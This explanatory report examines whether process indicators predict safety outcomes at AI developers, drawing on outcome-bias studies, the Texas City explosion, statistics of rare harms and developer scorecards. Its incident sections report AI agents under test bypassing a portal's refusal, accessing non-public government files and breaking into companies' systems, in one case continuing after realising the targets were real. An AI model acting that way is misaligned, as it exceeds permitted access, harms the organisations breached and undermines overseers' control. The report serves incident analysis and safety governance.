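# Process indicators as leading measures of safety decision quality at AI developers and regulators

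## What is a process indicator, and when does it count as a leading measure?

AI developers decide whether to train, release or withdraw a model, and regulators decide whether to permit, restrict or investigate it. Such a choice is a safety decision if it changes the risk that an AI system poses. A process indicator measures how people made the decision, for example whether outside testers had access to the model before release. An outcome indicator measures what followed, such as the number of incidents in the next year. Outcomes matter most, but serious harm from AI may come late or too rarely to count, so several groups now grade developers on their process. Whether these grades can forecast outcomes depends on distinctions that psychologists and accident investigators drew long before anyone applied them to AI.

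### One release, taken apart

A hypothetical developer called Alder has a new model that can operate a computer by itself for hours. The inputs to its managers' release decision are test results, an estimate of how much the model would help criminals break into networks, and a launch date that the sales team has already promised to customers. The process is what people do with these inputs. Two outside groups test the model for three weeks, the head of security objects in writing, the chief executive has to answer the objection, and a review board has the power to hold the launch. The decision is to launch on time with a filter that blocks most hacking requests, and the outcome is whatever happens afterward.

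Suppose the best evidence available at the time puts the chance of a serious break-in during the first year at 1%, and the benefits justify that risk. Alder's decision was still a good one even if the break-in happens. Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the people making it could have known, and bad luck afterwards doesn't change that. Managers at a rival, Birch, skip the outside testing and launch a similar model without the filter, at a risk of 5%. Birch still has a 95% chance of getting through the year without a serious break-in, and its managers could then point to a clean record.

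A year without an accident is almost no evidence that a company made a good decision, though an accident is real evidence that it made a bad one. Suppose an observer doesn't know which of the two companies she is looking at and thinks either equally likely. A year without a break-in lowers her probability that it is Birch from 50% to about 49% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99)), while a break-in raises it to about 83% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01)). If the break-in happens at Alder, she will wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that the company is Birch.

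### Outcome bias

People let the result of a decision colour their judgement of it even when they know the exact odds. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five experiments on this with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), after being told to judge the thinking that went into each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The students gave his physician's decision to operate a mean rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no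 still showed the bias.

Gambles leave less room for doubt than medical cases, in which a student might suspect that the doctor knew something extra. In the third experiment, 40 students judged a man who could take a sure $200 or an 80% chance of $300. They rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although the odds were the same. Even when he took the sure $200, the gamble's result affected their ratings, which were 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

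The fifth experiment is the strongest evidence against grading decisions by results, because students judged the better reasoning more harshly. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate who picks a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck is half red and the other has an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate draws from the unknown deck and then switches to the half-red one. Switching made sense only after a loss, because a black card is a reason to leave the unknown deck and a red card is a reason to stay. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate lost both times, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

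These were small samples from one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their analysis in advance and reran the heart surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The mean rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The study used a single scenario, and no group rated the decision without an outcome, so it remains unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Unlike in 1988, only 44 participants said that the outcome should definitely or probably be left out, though they also showed the bias (1.71 against 0.96).

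Outcomes can still be evidence of decision quality. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision maker had from information the judge also has. In their experiments the decision maker had no private information, so the outcome should not have affected how people judged the decision. When the decision maker knew much more than the judge does, they accept that a bad outcome is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge. Journalists and regulators looking at an AI developer from outside are in a similar position. A good process indicator would give them some of what the insiders knew and did.

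### Texas City and the trouble with two labels

Safety engineers call an indicator lagging if it records harm or failure after the event. A leading indicator predicts the outcome and changes before it does, early enough for people to act. An argument over a refinery explosion showed how easily the two labels can be confused.

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons, which shot out of a vent stack. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*. On the Board's recommendation, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its US refineries. In its report, the Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) warned that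 time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well". The same caution applies to Birch's quiet year. The panel also faulted BP for relying on lagging indicators where it needed leading ones.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, thought this second diagnosis was wrong. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) agreed that BP had relied on figures such as injuries that led to days off work, but argued that such figures measure the wrong hazard, whether they are leading or lagging. Most injuries at a plant come from hazards such as falls, trips and vehicles, which engineers class as personal safety. Process safety is about escapes of toxic or flammable material, which can kill many people at once but barely show in the injury statistics until that happens.

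The refinery's own numbers bear him out. Before the explosion its recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce because the rate had improved so much. Three people died at the site that same year, two of them in process-related accidents, but the official injury rate excludes deaths. Meanwhile the count of leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52%. BP's managers had this figure, and process safety did not feature in their bonus contracts. By most definitions a count of leaks is a lagging indicator, and yet it was moving in the right direction to warn them. (One refinery cannot establish that leaks predict explosions, of course. For that, someone would also have to look at the refineries where leaks rose and nothing blew up.)

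The panel had seen the same mistake and, in a statement quoted by CBS News, criticised BP for treating better injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. Hopkins acknowledges this. He objects only that the panel mixed up two separate distinctions in places and then recommended, as its most important new measure, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process injuries, which is a lagging indicator.

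Hopkins found similar confusion in a guide the panel had drawn on, published in 2006 by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. He showed that the guide labels its three types of measure in three incompatible ways.

| Type of measure | Example | Label under the guide's formal definition | Label in most of its examples | Label if leading means "input" and lagging means "outcome" |
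|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | None | Leading | Leading |
| Failures that testing reveals | Share of alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail in operation | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The middle row would be ambiguous for AI too. If Alder's testers find before launch that the filter lets through one in ten hacking requests, that rate counts as leading under one part of the guide and lagging under another.

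Hopkins proposed measuring how well the controls work, whatever the indicators are called. Where controls fail in use often enough to give a meaningful rate, he would count those failures. Where they fail too rarely, he would count earlier events in the chain of causes, going back "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences". How far back depends on scale, since a whole industry may have enough deaths for an annual rate, while a single site can go years without one. He ranked measures of safety activity last, because a plant can run every test on schedule and find that much of its equipment fails. In his coal mining example, doubling the number of safety audits would not show that safety had improved if just as many miners died.

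This ranking is a problem for anyone who wants to grade AI developers on process, because indicators such as whether outsiders tested a model or a board reviewed it measure activity. The best defence of such indicators, by Hopkins's own reasoning, is that any one developer may have too few severe failures to calculate a rate.

BP's offshore business had much the same problem. After the 2010 blowout at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that BP's corporate policies focused on production, personal safety and lagging indicators. In earlier findings reported by Insurance Journal (2012), the Board described the offshore industry's lagging indicators as "infrequent". By Hopkins's argument, their infrequency is a more serious defect than the fact that they lag.

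### Three conditions for a leading measure

A process indicator has to meet three conditions before it counts as a leading measure of decision quality:

1. People can observe it before the outcome.
2. It comes early enough for someone to act on it.
3. Among organisations with equal hazard exposure, those that score high have a lower chance of causing serious harm than those that score low.

Hazard exposure here means how much danger an organisation handles, for example how capable its models are and how widely they act.

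Observation and timing can mostly be checked from dates, though the answer depends on which decision someone hopes to influence. A contract that gives outside testers three weeks with a model can be seen before launch. If the testers' report comes out on launch day, it is too late to affect the launch, but a regulator could still use it to order the model withdrawn.

Prediction is the hard part. Write *H* for serious harm within a set period after the decision, *S* for the score and *E* for hazard exposure. The condition is then

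P(*H* | *S* = high, *E* = *e*) < P(*H* | *S* = low, *E* = *e*)

The vertical bar means "given that". Among organisations that handle the same amount of danger, *e*, those with a high score must have a lower probability of serious harm than those with a low score. If the two probabilities are equal, the score may describe something admirable, but it does not help predict serious harm.

Harm can be used to test a measure of decision quality, even though good decisions can end badly, because luck evens out over many decisions. A single launch like Alder's or Birch's will probably lead to no serious break-ins, but a thousand like Alder's would lead to about 10 and a thousand like Birch's to about 50.

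Ignoring exposure can reverse the apparent effect of good process. Suppose developers with high process scores make 1,000 releases, 800 of powerful models and 200 of weak ones, while low scorers make 200 of powerful models and 800 of weak ones. Suppose good process halves the risk of harm per release, from 20% to 10% for powerful models and from 2% to 1% for weak ones. The high scorers would have 82 harmful releases (80 + 2) and the low scorers 56 (40 + 16). Someone who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that good process increases risk.

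A score that passes this test still has two limits. The formula measures only harm, so a regulator who refused every permit would score very well while making many bad decisions, because the quality of a decision also depends on the benefits given up. The formula also does not require that the process cause the safety. Careful developers may invite outside testers and also be safer for unrelated reasons. An insurer who only wants a forecast can still use the score, but if a legislator made outside testing compulsory, careless developers might raise their scores and stay as dangerous as before. Some other fields have records of both process and outcome, which allow at least a direct test of the forecast.

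The candidate indicators for AI fall into three groups. Participation indicators record who had a say in a decision, such as the outside testers and the dissenting head of security at Alder. Staged assessment indicators record whether reviews took place at several set points and whether each review could stop or change what came next. Follow-through indicators record whether an organisation kept its commitments and corrected the problems it found.

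## How long do the results of a safety decision take to show?

The wait to test these indicators against outcomes has four parts. Suppose Alder launches its model in January. Criminals get past the filter and break into a hospital's network in April (decision to harm). The hospital's staff notice in June (harm to detection), and Alder tells the public in August (detection to disclosure). The following spring, investigators agree that the filter was at fault rather than, say, the hospital's old software (disclosure to agreement on the cause). A regulator who counted public incidents in July would find none involving Alder, although the harm happened three months earlier. In August she would know about the break-in, but not whether the launch decision contributed to it.

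### Three incidents from 2026

The best-documented real case is an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's statement that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. When the portal refused it some of the data, the agent got around the refusal and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

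Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline using emails later tabled in parliament, which give unusually exact dates. The breach happened early on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in UTC). OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time.

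OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of a more conspicuous intrusion in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then searched billions of earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. It reported the Medicare breach four weeks after finding it and attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

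The other two cases involve Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers. Faults in its test setup gave models access to the real internet. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May, during a test about a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Google confirmed the breaches on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*).

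The intervals in the table follow from these dates. Those for Anthropic and Google depend on the assumption that both learned of the breaches in late July, when Irregular contacted them.

| Part of the delay | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, tests from April | Google, Gemini test in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to harm | Decision undated; breach on June 19 | Decision undated; first breach in April | Decision undated; breaches in May |
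| Harm to detection | 54 days | Three to four months for the earliest breach | Two to three months |
| Detection to disclosure | 29 days to the agency, 43 to the public | Days | Seven to eight weeks to the public |
| Disclosure to agreement on the cause | Review finished within seven weeks; findings unpublished | Fault in the test setup accepted; the model's part unsettled | Fault in the test setup accepted; Google denies misalignment |

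The time between the decision and the harm was probably short in all three cases, because the decision that mattered was how to run a test, and the models did the damage during the test. It could be much longer after a public release, as with medicines whose side effects are discovered years after approval. In these three cases, most of the known delay came from people not noticing the damage. By July 15 all three incidents had happened, but a count of public reports would have included none of them.

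Google's case shows that the third part may never end on its own. The company told the businesses that Gemini had entered, and a spokesperson said that it had notified authorities. But it saw no need for a public announcement because the hacks had not harmed those businesses, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Without the newspaper report, outsiders might still not know of any such incidents at Google.

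Developers can shorten the delay. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is much faster than 83 days, though it is only one case and relies on the company's own account.

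### Agreeing on what went wrong

An assessment of the Australian breaches in the first week would have understated their severity, because early accounts described a milder incident than later ones did. OpenAI's email of September 10 reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement that IT-Online relayed at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Officials also knew that OpenAI's models had contacted three other government sites, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that these contacts appeared to be "entirely normal", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had obtained internal configuration data from two of the sites and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the third.

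People can disagree about the cause of an incident even after the facts are settled. The Medicare breach required a model that kept trying after it was refused, a company that ran it without its usual safeguards, and an outdated portal with a security flaw. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems hadn't detected the intrusion. Each of these points to a different decision by a different organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government reviewed the case and accepted all 18 resulting recommendations on November 10, but did not publish the findings.

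The disagreement over the Irregular tests is narrower. Irregular says it has fixed the problems on its side. Google argues that Gemini wasn't misaligned (acting against what its developers intended), since it took the real websites for part of the test and stopped once it realised they weren't. ETV Bharat noted that Anthropic's Claude didn't stop when it realised the same thing. If the setup fully explains the incidents, they are evidence that developers check their contractors poorly. If the model's behaviour matters too, they are also evidence about how Anthropic trained Claude. A researcher testing whether, say, staged assessment prevents harm would have to choose between these readings before counting the incidents for or against it.

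### Why rare harms teach slowly

Even if all four delays disappeared and everyone learned of each serious harm and its cause on the same day, counting harms would still be a slow way to judge safety decisions, because serious harms are rare and luck has a large effect on small counts.

A researcher might compare two groups of developers with equal hazard exposure, one with poor process scores and one with good scores, observing each group for *T* developer-years (a developer-year is one developer observed for one year). Suppose the group with poor scores causes serious harm at a rate of *a* events per developer-year and the other group at a lower rate, *b*. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The expected counts are then *aT* and *bT*, so the expected difference is (*a* − *b*)*T*, and the standard deviation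 of the difference is √((*a* + *b*)*T*).

She has to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. The usual choice is 5% significance, which means that if the groups were equally safe, luck alone would produce a "significant" difference only 5% of the time. For that, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. The usual choice for power is 80%, meaning that she will detect a real difference four times out of five. For that, the expected difference has to sit another 0.84 standard deviations above the bar. Putting the two together gives

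(*a* − *b*)*T* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((*a* + *b*)*T*)

and solving for *T* gives

*T* = 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

With rates of 2% and 1% a year, the sum is 0.03 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each group needs 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.0001 = 2,352 developer-years. The last column of the next table assumes that a scorecard covers nine developers and that each group gets half of the observation time.

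| Yearly rates in the two groups | Developer-years per group | Expected events | Calendar years with nine developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 2,352 | 47 and 24 | 523 |
| 5% and 1% (Birch and Alder) | 294 | 15 and 3 | 65 |
| 2 events and 1 event | 24 | 47 and 24 | 5 |

A study of nine developers would have to run for more than five centuries to show that good process halves a 2% risk. Even a fivefold difference, like the one between Birch and Alder, would take 65 years to show. Nobody could run such a study, because the models, safeguards and companies would change many times before it ended, leaving no steady rate to measure. Scoring each release separately wouldn't help, because it would add rows of data but the number of accidents would stay the same.

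It takes about 70 events in total to tell two rates apart when one is twice the other. That number is the same for the first and last rows of the table, but the time needed depends on how quickly the events occur.

A clean record is just as uninformative on this scale. If each of the nine developers had a serious accident once every three years on average, which would be an alarming rate, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them had one in a given year (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). One year without a serious accident anywhere in the industry therefore can't rule out accident rates much below that.

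The formula treats the difference between two counts as if it followed a bell curve. This approximation works well enough with 24 and 47 events but poorly with 3, so the figure for Birch and Alder is only a rough guide. Recording whether each developer had any accident in a year, rather than how many, barely changes the first row (about 2,310 developer-years).

The assumption that events are independent matters more, because one failure can produce several events. Irregular's faulty setup led to breaches at several developers, and Gemini alone got into three companies. If every underlying failure produced three recorded events, the observation time would triple, from the 24 developer-years in the last row to about 71, and the nine developers would need almost 16 years.

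### Precursor events

The last row of the table shows why precursor events are attractive as indicators. These are failures and near misses that do little harm but lie on the same causal path as a serious accident. Hopkins likewise advised people working in industrial safety to go back along the chain of causes to something frequent enough to count. The three incidents of 2026 are plausible precursors. In each, a model under test got into a real organisation's systems without permission and, as far as anyone has shown, did little damage. With a more capable model or a more sensitive target, the same sequence could lead to a serious accident.

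If one in every hundred such breaches leads to serious harm, developers with two breaches a year would have a 2% yearly risk of serious harm and developers with one would have a 1% risk, the rates in the first row of the table. Counting breaches would show the difference between the two groups in about five years, whereas counting cases of serious harm would take five centuries.

This shortcut works only if a breach is about equally likely to turn serious in both groups. If developers with two breaches a year had safeguards that let only one in 400 turn serious, their yearly risk would be 0.5%. They would be safer than developers with one breach a year, even though their count would be twice as high. Google's defence of Gemini comes close to this argument, since the company holds that its safeguards worked when the model stopped. An observer who accepts that would want separate counts for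 breaches that the model stopped and breaches that it didn't, as in Claude's case. Each count would then include fewer events, which would lengthen the wait again.

Precursor counts also depend on whether developers search for incidents. A developer that had never searched would have had a lower count than OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and later revealed that its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face break-in and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Anthropic also reported a fourth hacking incident, after the three it had disclosed in July.

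Missed events increase the observation time needed even when both groups miss the same share of them. If each group finds half of its breaches, the time needed rises from 24 developer-years to 47. Unequal searching is worse because it can reverse the comparison, in which case more years of observation would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a careful developer has one breach a year and finds them all, while a careless one has two and finds 40% of them. The careful developer will record 1.0 breaches a year and the careless one 0.8.

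The people affected could in principle provide a count of incidents that doesn't depend on the developer's diligence. They didn't in the Medicare case, because Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI.

### Who has to report

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers of the most capable models should report safety incidents to governments, including "harms that did not materialize". They noted that the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports at the time, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and didn't track near misses. An intrusion that did little damage and involved an unreleased model would fall outside the database on both grounds.

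Under their proposal, governments would also receive details of models in development, while information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers. Only developers that contributed reports would receive any, to prevent free-riding. The Irregular tests are a good argument for this kind of sharing. Models broke out of one developer's tests in April and another's in May, and an early warning from the first developer might have protected the second. But a reporting scheme can share only what its members know, so somebody would have had to notice the April breaches in April.

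Reporting incidents honestly makes a developer look worse than rivals that don't report, so voluntary schemes tend to miss the developers that regulators most need to hear from. In Australia, companies could still choose in November whether to disclose incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

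Many reports in November suggested that Australia had created a mandatory reporting duty for AI companies. Albanese told journalists that the review had called for "mandatory AI company reporting" of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, as quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The recommendation is weaker, saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny. The review created no new duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Albanese said that national standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the government, and companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory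 AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act imposed reporting obligations on providers of high-risk systems. The Australian government wants common international standards for reporting safety incidents, according to the *Terms of Reference* for the review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published in September. Common standards would make precursor counts easier to compare, since a developer's total would depend less on which country's definition it followed.

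Much will depend on what triggers the duty to report. If companies had to report only incidents that caused harm, Google could have left the Gemini breaches unreported for the reason it gave in September. A rule covering any unauthorised access by an agent would have included them, whether or not the model was misaligned. The deadline also matters. A 48-hour limit starting at detection would have removed almost all of the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia after noticing the breach, but none of the 54 days before it noticed.

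## Which scorecards rate how AI developers make safety decisions?

It could take decades to collect enough accident data to compare developers, so several groups grade their safety processes in the meantime. The two most detailed scorecards come from nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute has experts grade whole companies on practices ranging from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. SaferAI, in France, grades only each company's frontier safety framework, the document in which the company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.

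### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (mainly preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The six risk assessment indicators include whether independent experts had meaningful access to a model before its release, and whether the company ran human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm.

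The institute's staff begin by collecting evidence on each indicator from company policies, model cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and limits), research papers, benchmark results and news coverage. On April 20, 2026, they also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters that developers rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing rules, ties to outside testers and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. Not replying can lower a company's rating because it leaves gaps in the evidence and because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

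On June 3 the staff stopped collecting evidence and passed it to seven reviewers, a mix of machine learning professors and governance experts. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They graded against absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. The institute did not set weights for the indicators within a domain. Two reviewers could therefore grade the same evidence differently. If one cared mostly about independent testing and gave a D, and the other cared about the range of tests and gave a B, the grades would average to a C.

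To get the overall score, the institute converts the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
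| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

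The table rounds letter grades down. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the table lists it as a C, although the text of the institute's report gives it a C+. Each of the six domains counts equally toward the total, regardless of how many indicators it contains. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would count 2.5 times as much as each of the ten information-sharing indicators.

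Chinese companies' grades partly reflect Chinese law. These companies make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, so the reviewers received a summary of the Chinese rules that apply to each domain. The institute concedes that the ratings of Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are due more to the regulatory environment than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Such grades might still help forecast harm, but they would be evidence about the regulator's decisions as much as the companies'.

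The summer index is the fourth edition. According to the Future of Life Institute, earlier ones appeared in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. If that schedule holds, the next is due around the end of 2026. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) still presented the summer grades as current on August 9, and cautioned that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

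Comparing editions is a little risky because the institute has added two indicators since December, on major safety incidents and on military use. Both are in the current harms category, where xAI got an F after reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. xAI fell from fourth place overall to seventh. Its conduct may have worsened, or the new indicator may have picked up conduct that earlier editions missed. xAI also skipped the survey for the first time.

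The evidence cutoff was sixteen days before the Medicare breach. The first break-ins by Claude and Gemini had already happened, but they became known too late for the reviewers to count them.

### SaferAI's study of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and then did so. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, where 0% means its framework doesn't mention the matter and 100% means its approach is exemplary. Firm language ("we will") scores higher than discretionary language ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, and a colleague scored the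 fourth, governance. Two more people then checked all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
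| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

For one risk analysis criterion, the researchers check whether a company has stated its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for each type of risk. A description in words is enough. One sentence in xAI's framework sets the limit for misuse at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whether from weapons of mass destruction or from a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure. The framework sets no limit for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, so the researchers gave it 50% on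 this criterion.

The 50% then passes through four rounds of averaging:

1. Two other criteria of equal weight ask for risk tolerances with probabilities attached. xAI got 0% on both, so its average for stating a tolerance is 17%.
2. Stating a tolerance makes up 80% of a larger group. The other 20% is about how the company arrived at the tolerance, where xAI got 0%. The group score is 13%.
3. That group makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. xAI scored 25% on the remaining 65%, so its score for the dimension is 21%.
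4. The dimension is one of four with equal weight, and the average of the four is 16%.

The sentence about deaths and damages therefore contributes 0.50 × 1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 1.2 of xAI's 16 percentage points. If xAI had added a similar limit for loss of control and earned full marks, its overall score would have risen to about 17%.

The scoring takes judgement even at this level of detail. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI got 10% for this definition on one of the criteria that ask for probabilities, although it gave no probability. xAI got 0% on the same criterion for a definition that looks much the same. Readers can see and dispute such choices because SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. The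 Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace a company's C+ to a particular fact.

Some criteria don't distinguish between the companies. For example, all twelve scored 0% for a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The same is true of human uplift trials in the AI Safety Index, since no company had run them on the flagship models under review.

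### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Much of the risk analysis score depends on whether a framework defines two kinds of measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for how much risk a model poses, and a key control indicator (KCI) is one for how well the safeguards work. SaferAI wants companies to commit to a rule that when the KRI reaches a set level, the KCI must reach its own set level. If it can't, the company pauses development or deployment until it can.

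Alder, for instance, could use the share of a set of hacking tasks its model completes as a key risk indicator (KRI), and the share of hacking requests that get past its filter as a key control indicator (KCI). Its framework might require the filter to let through fewer than 1% of requests once the model completes half the tasks. If testers then found that 10% got through, Alder would have to hold the launch.

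KCIs are close to what Hopkins recommended for industrial plants, but SaferAI scores only whether a framework sets KCI thresholds and doesn't collect the indicators' actual readings. Few frameworks set numerical thresholds. For safeguards against misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10% on this criterion and the other ten companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 50% for the security of the models themselves, because it refers to a published scale of security levels from the research institute RAND.

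Numerical thresholds for key risk indicators (KRIs) are also scarce, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on them. Many frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research is one of the more exact. A model crosses it if progress worth a model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

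When a threshold has no number, an outsider can't tell afterwards whether a launch broke the company's own rule. Stelling and colleagues likewise judge the commitments across the frameworks to be so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will decide, or to establish later whether it kept them. This is a serious weakness if the frameworks are to be used as a leading measure.

### What 54% would take

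The researchers describe their standard as aspirational because it comes from industries with decades of practice. To see what is feasible now, they took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. A company that copied all the best provisions would score 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

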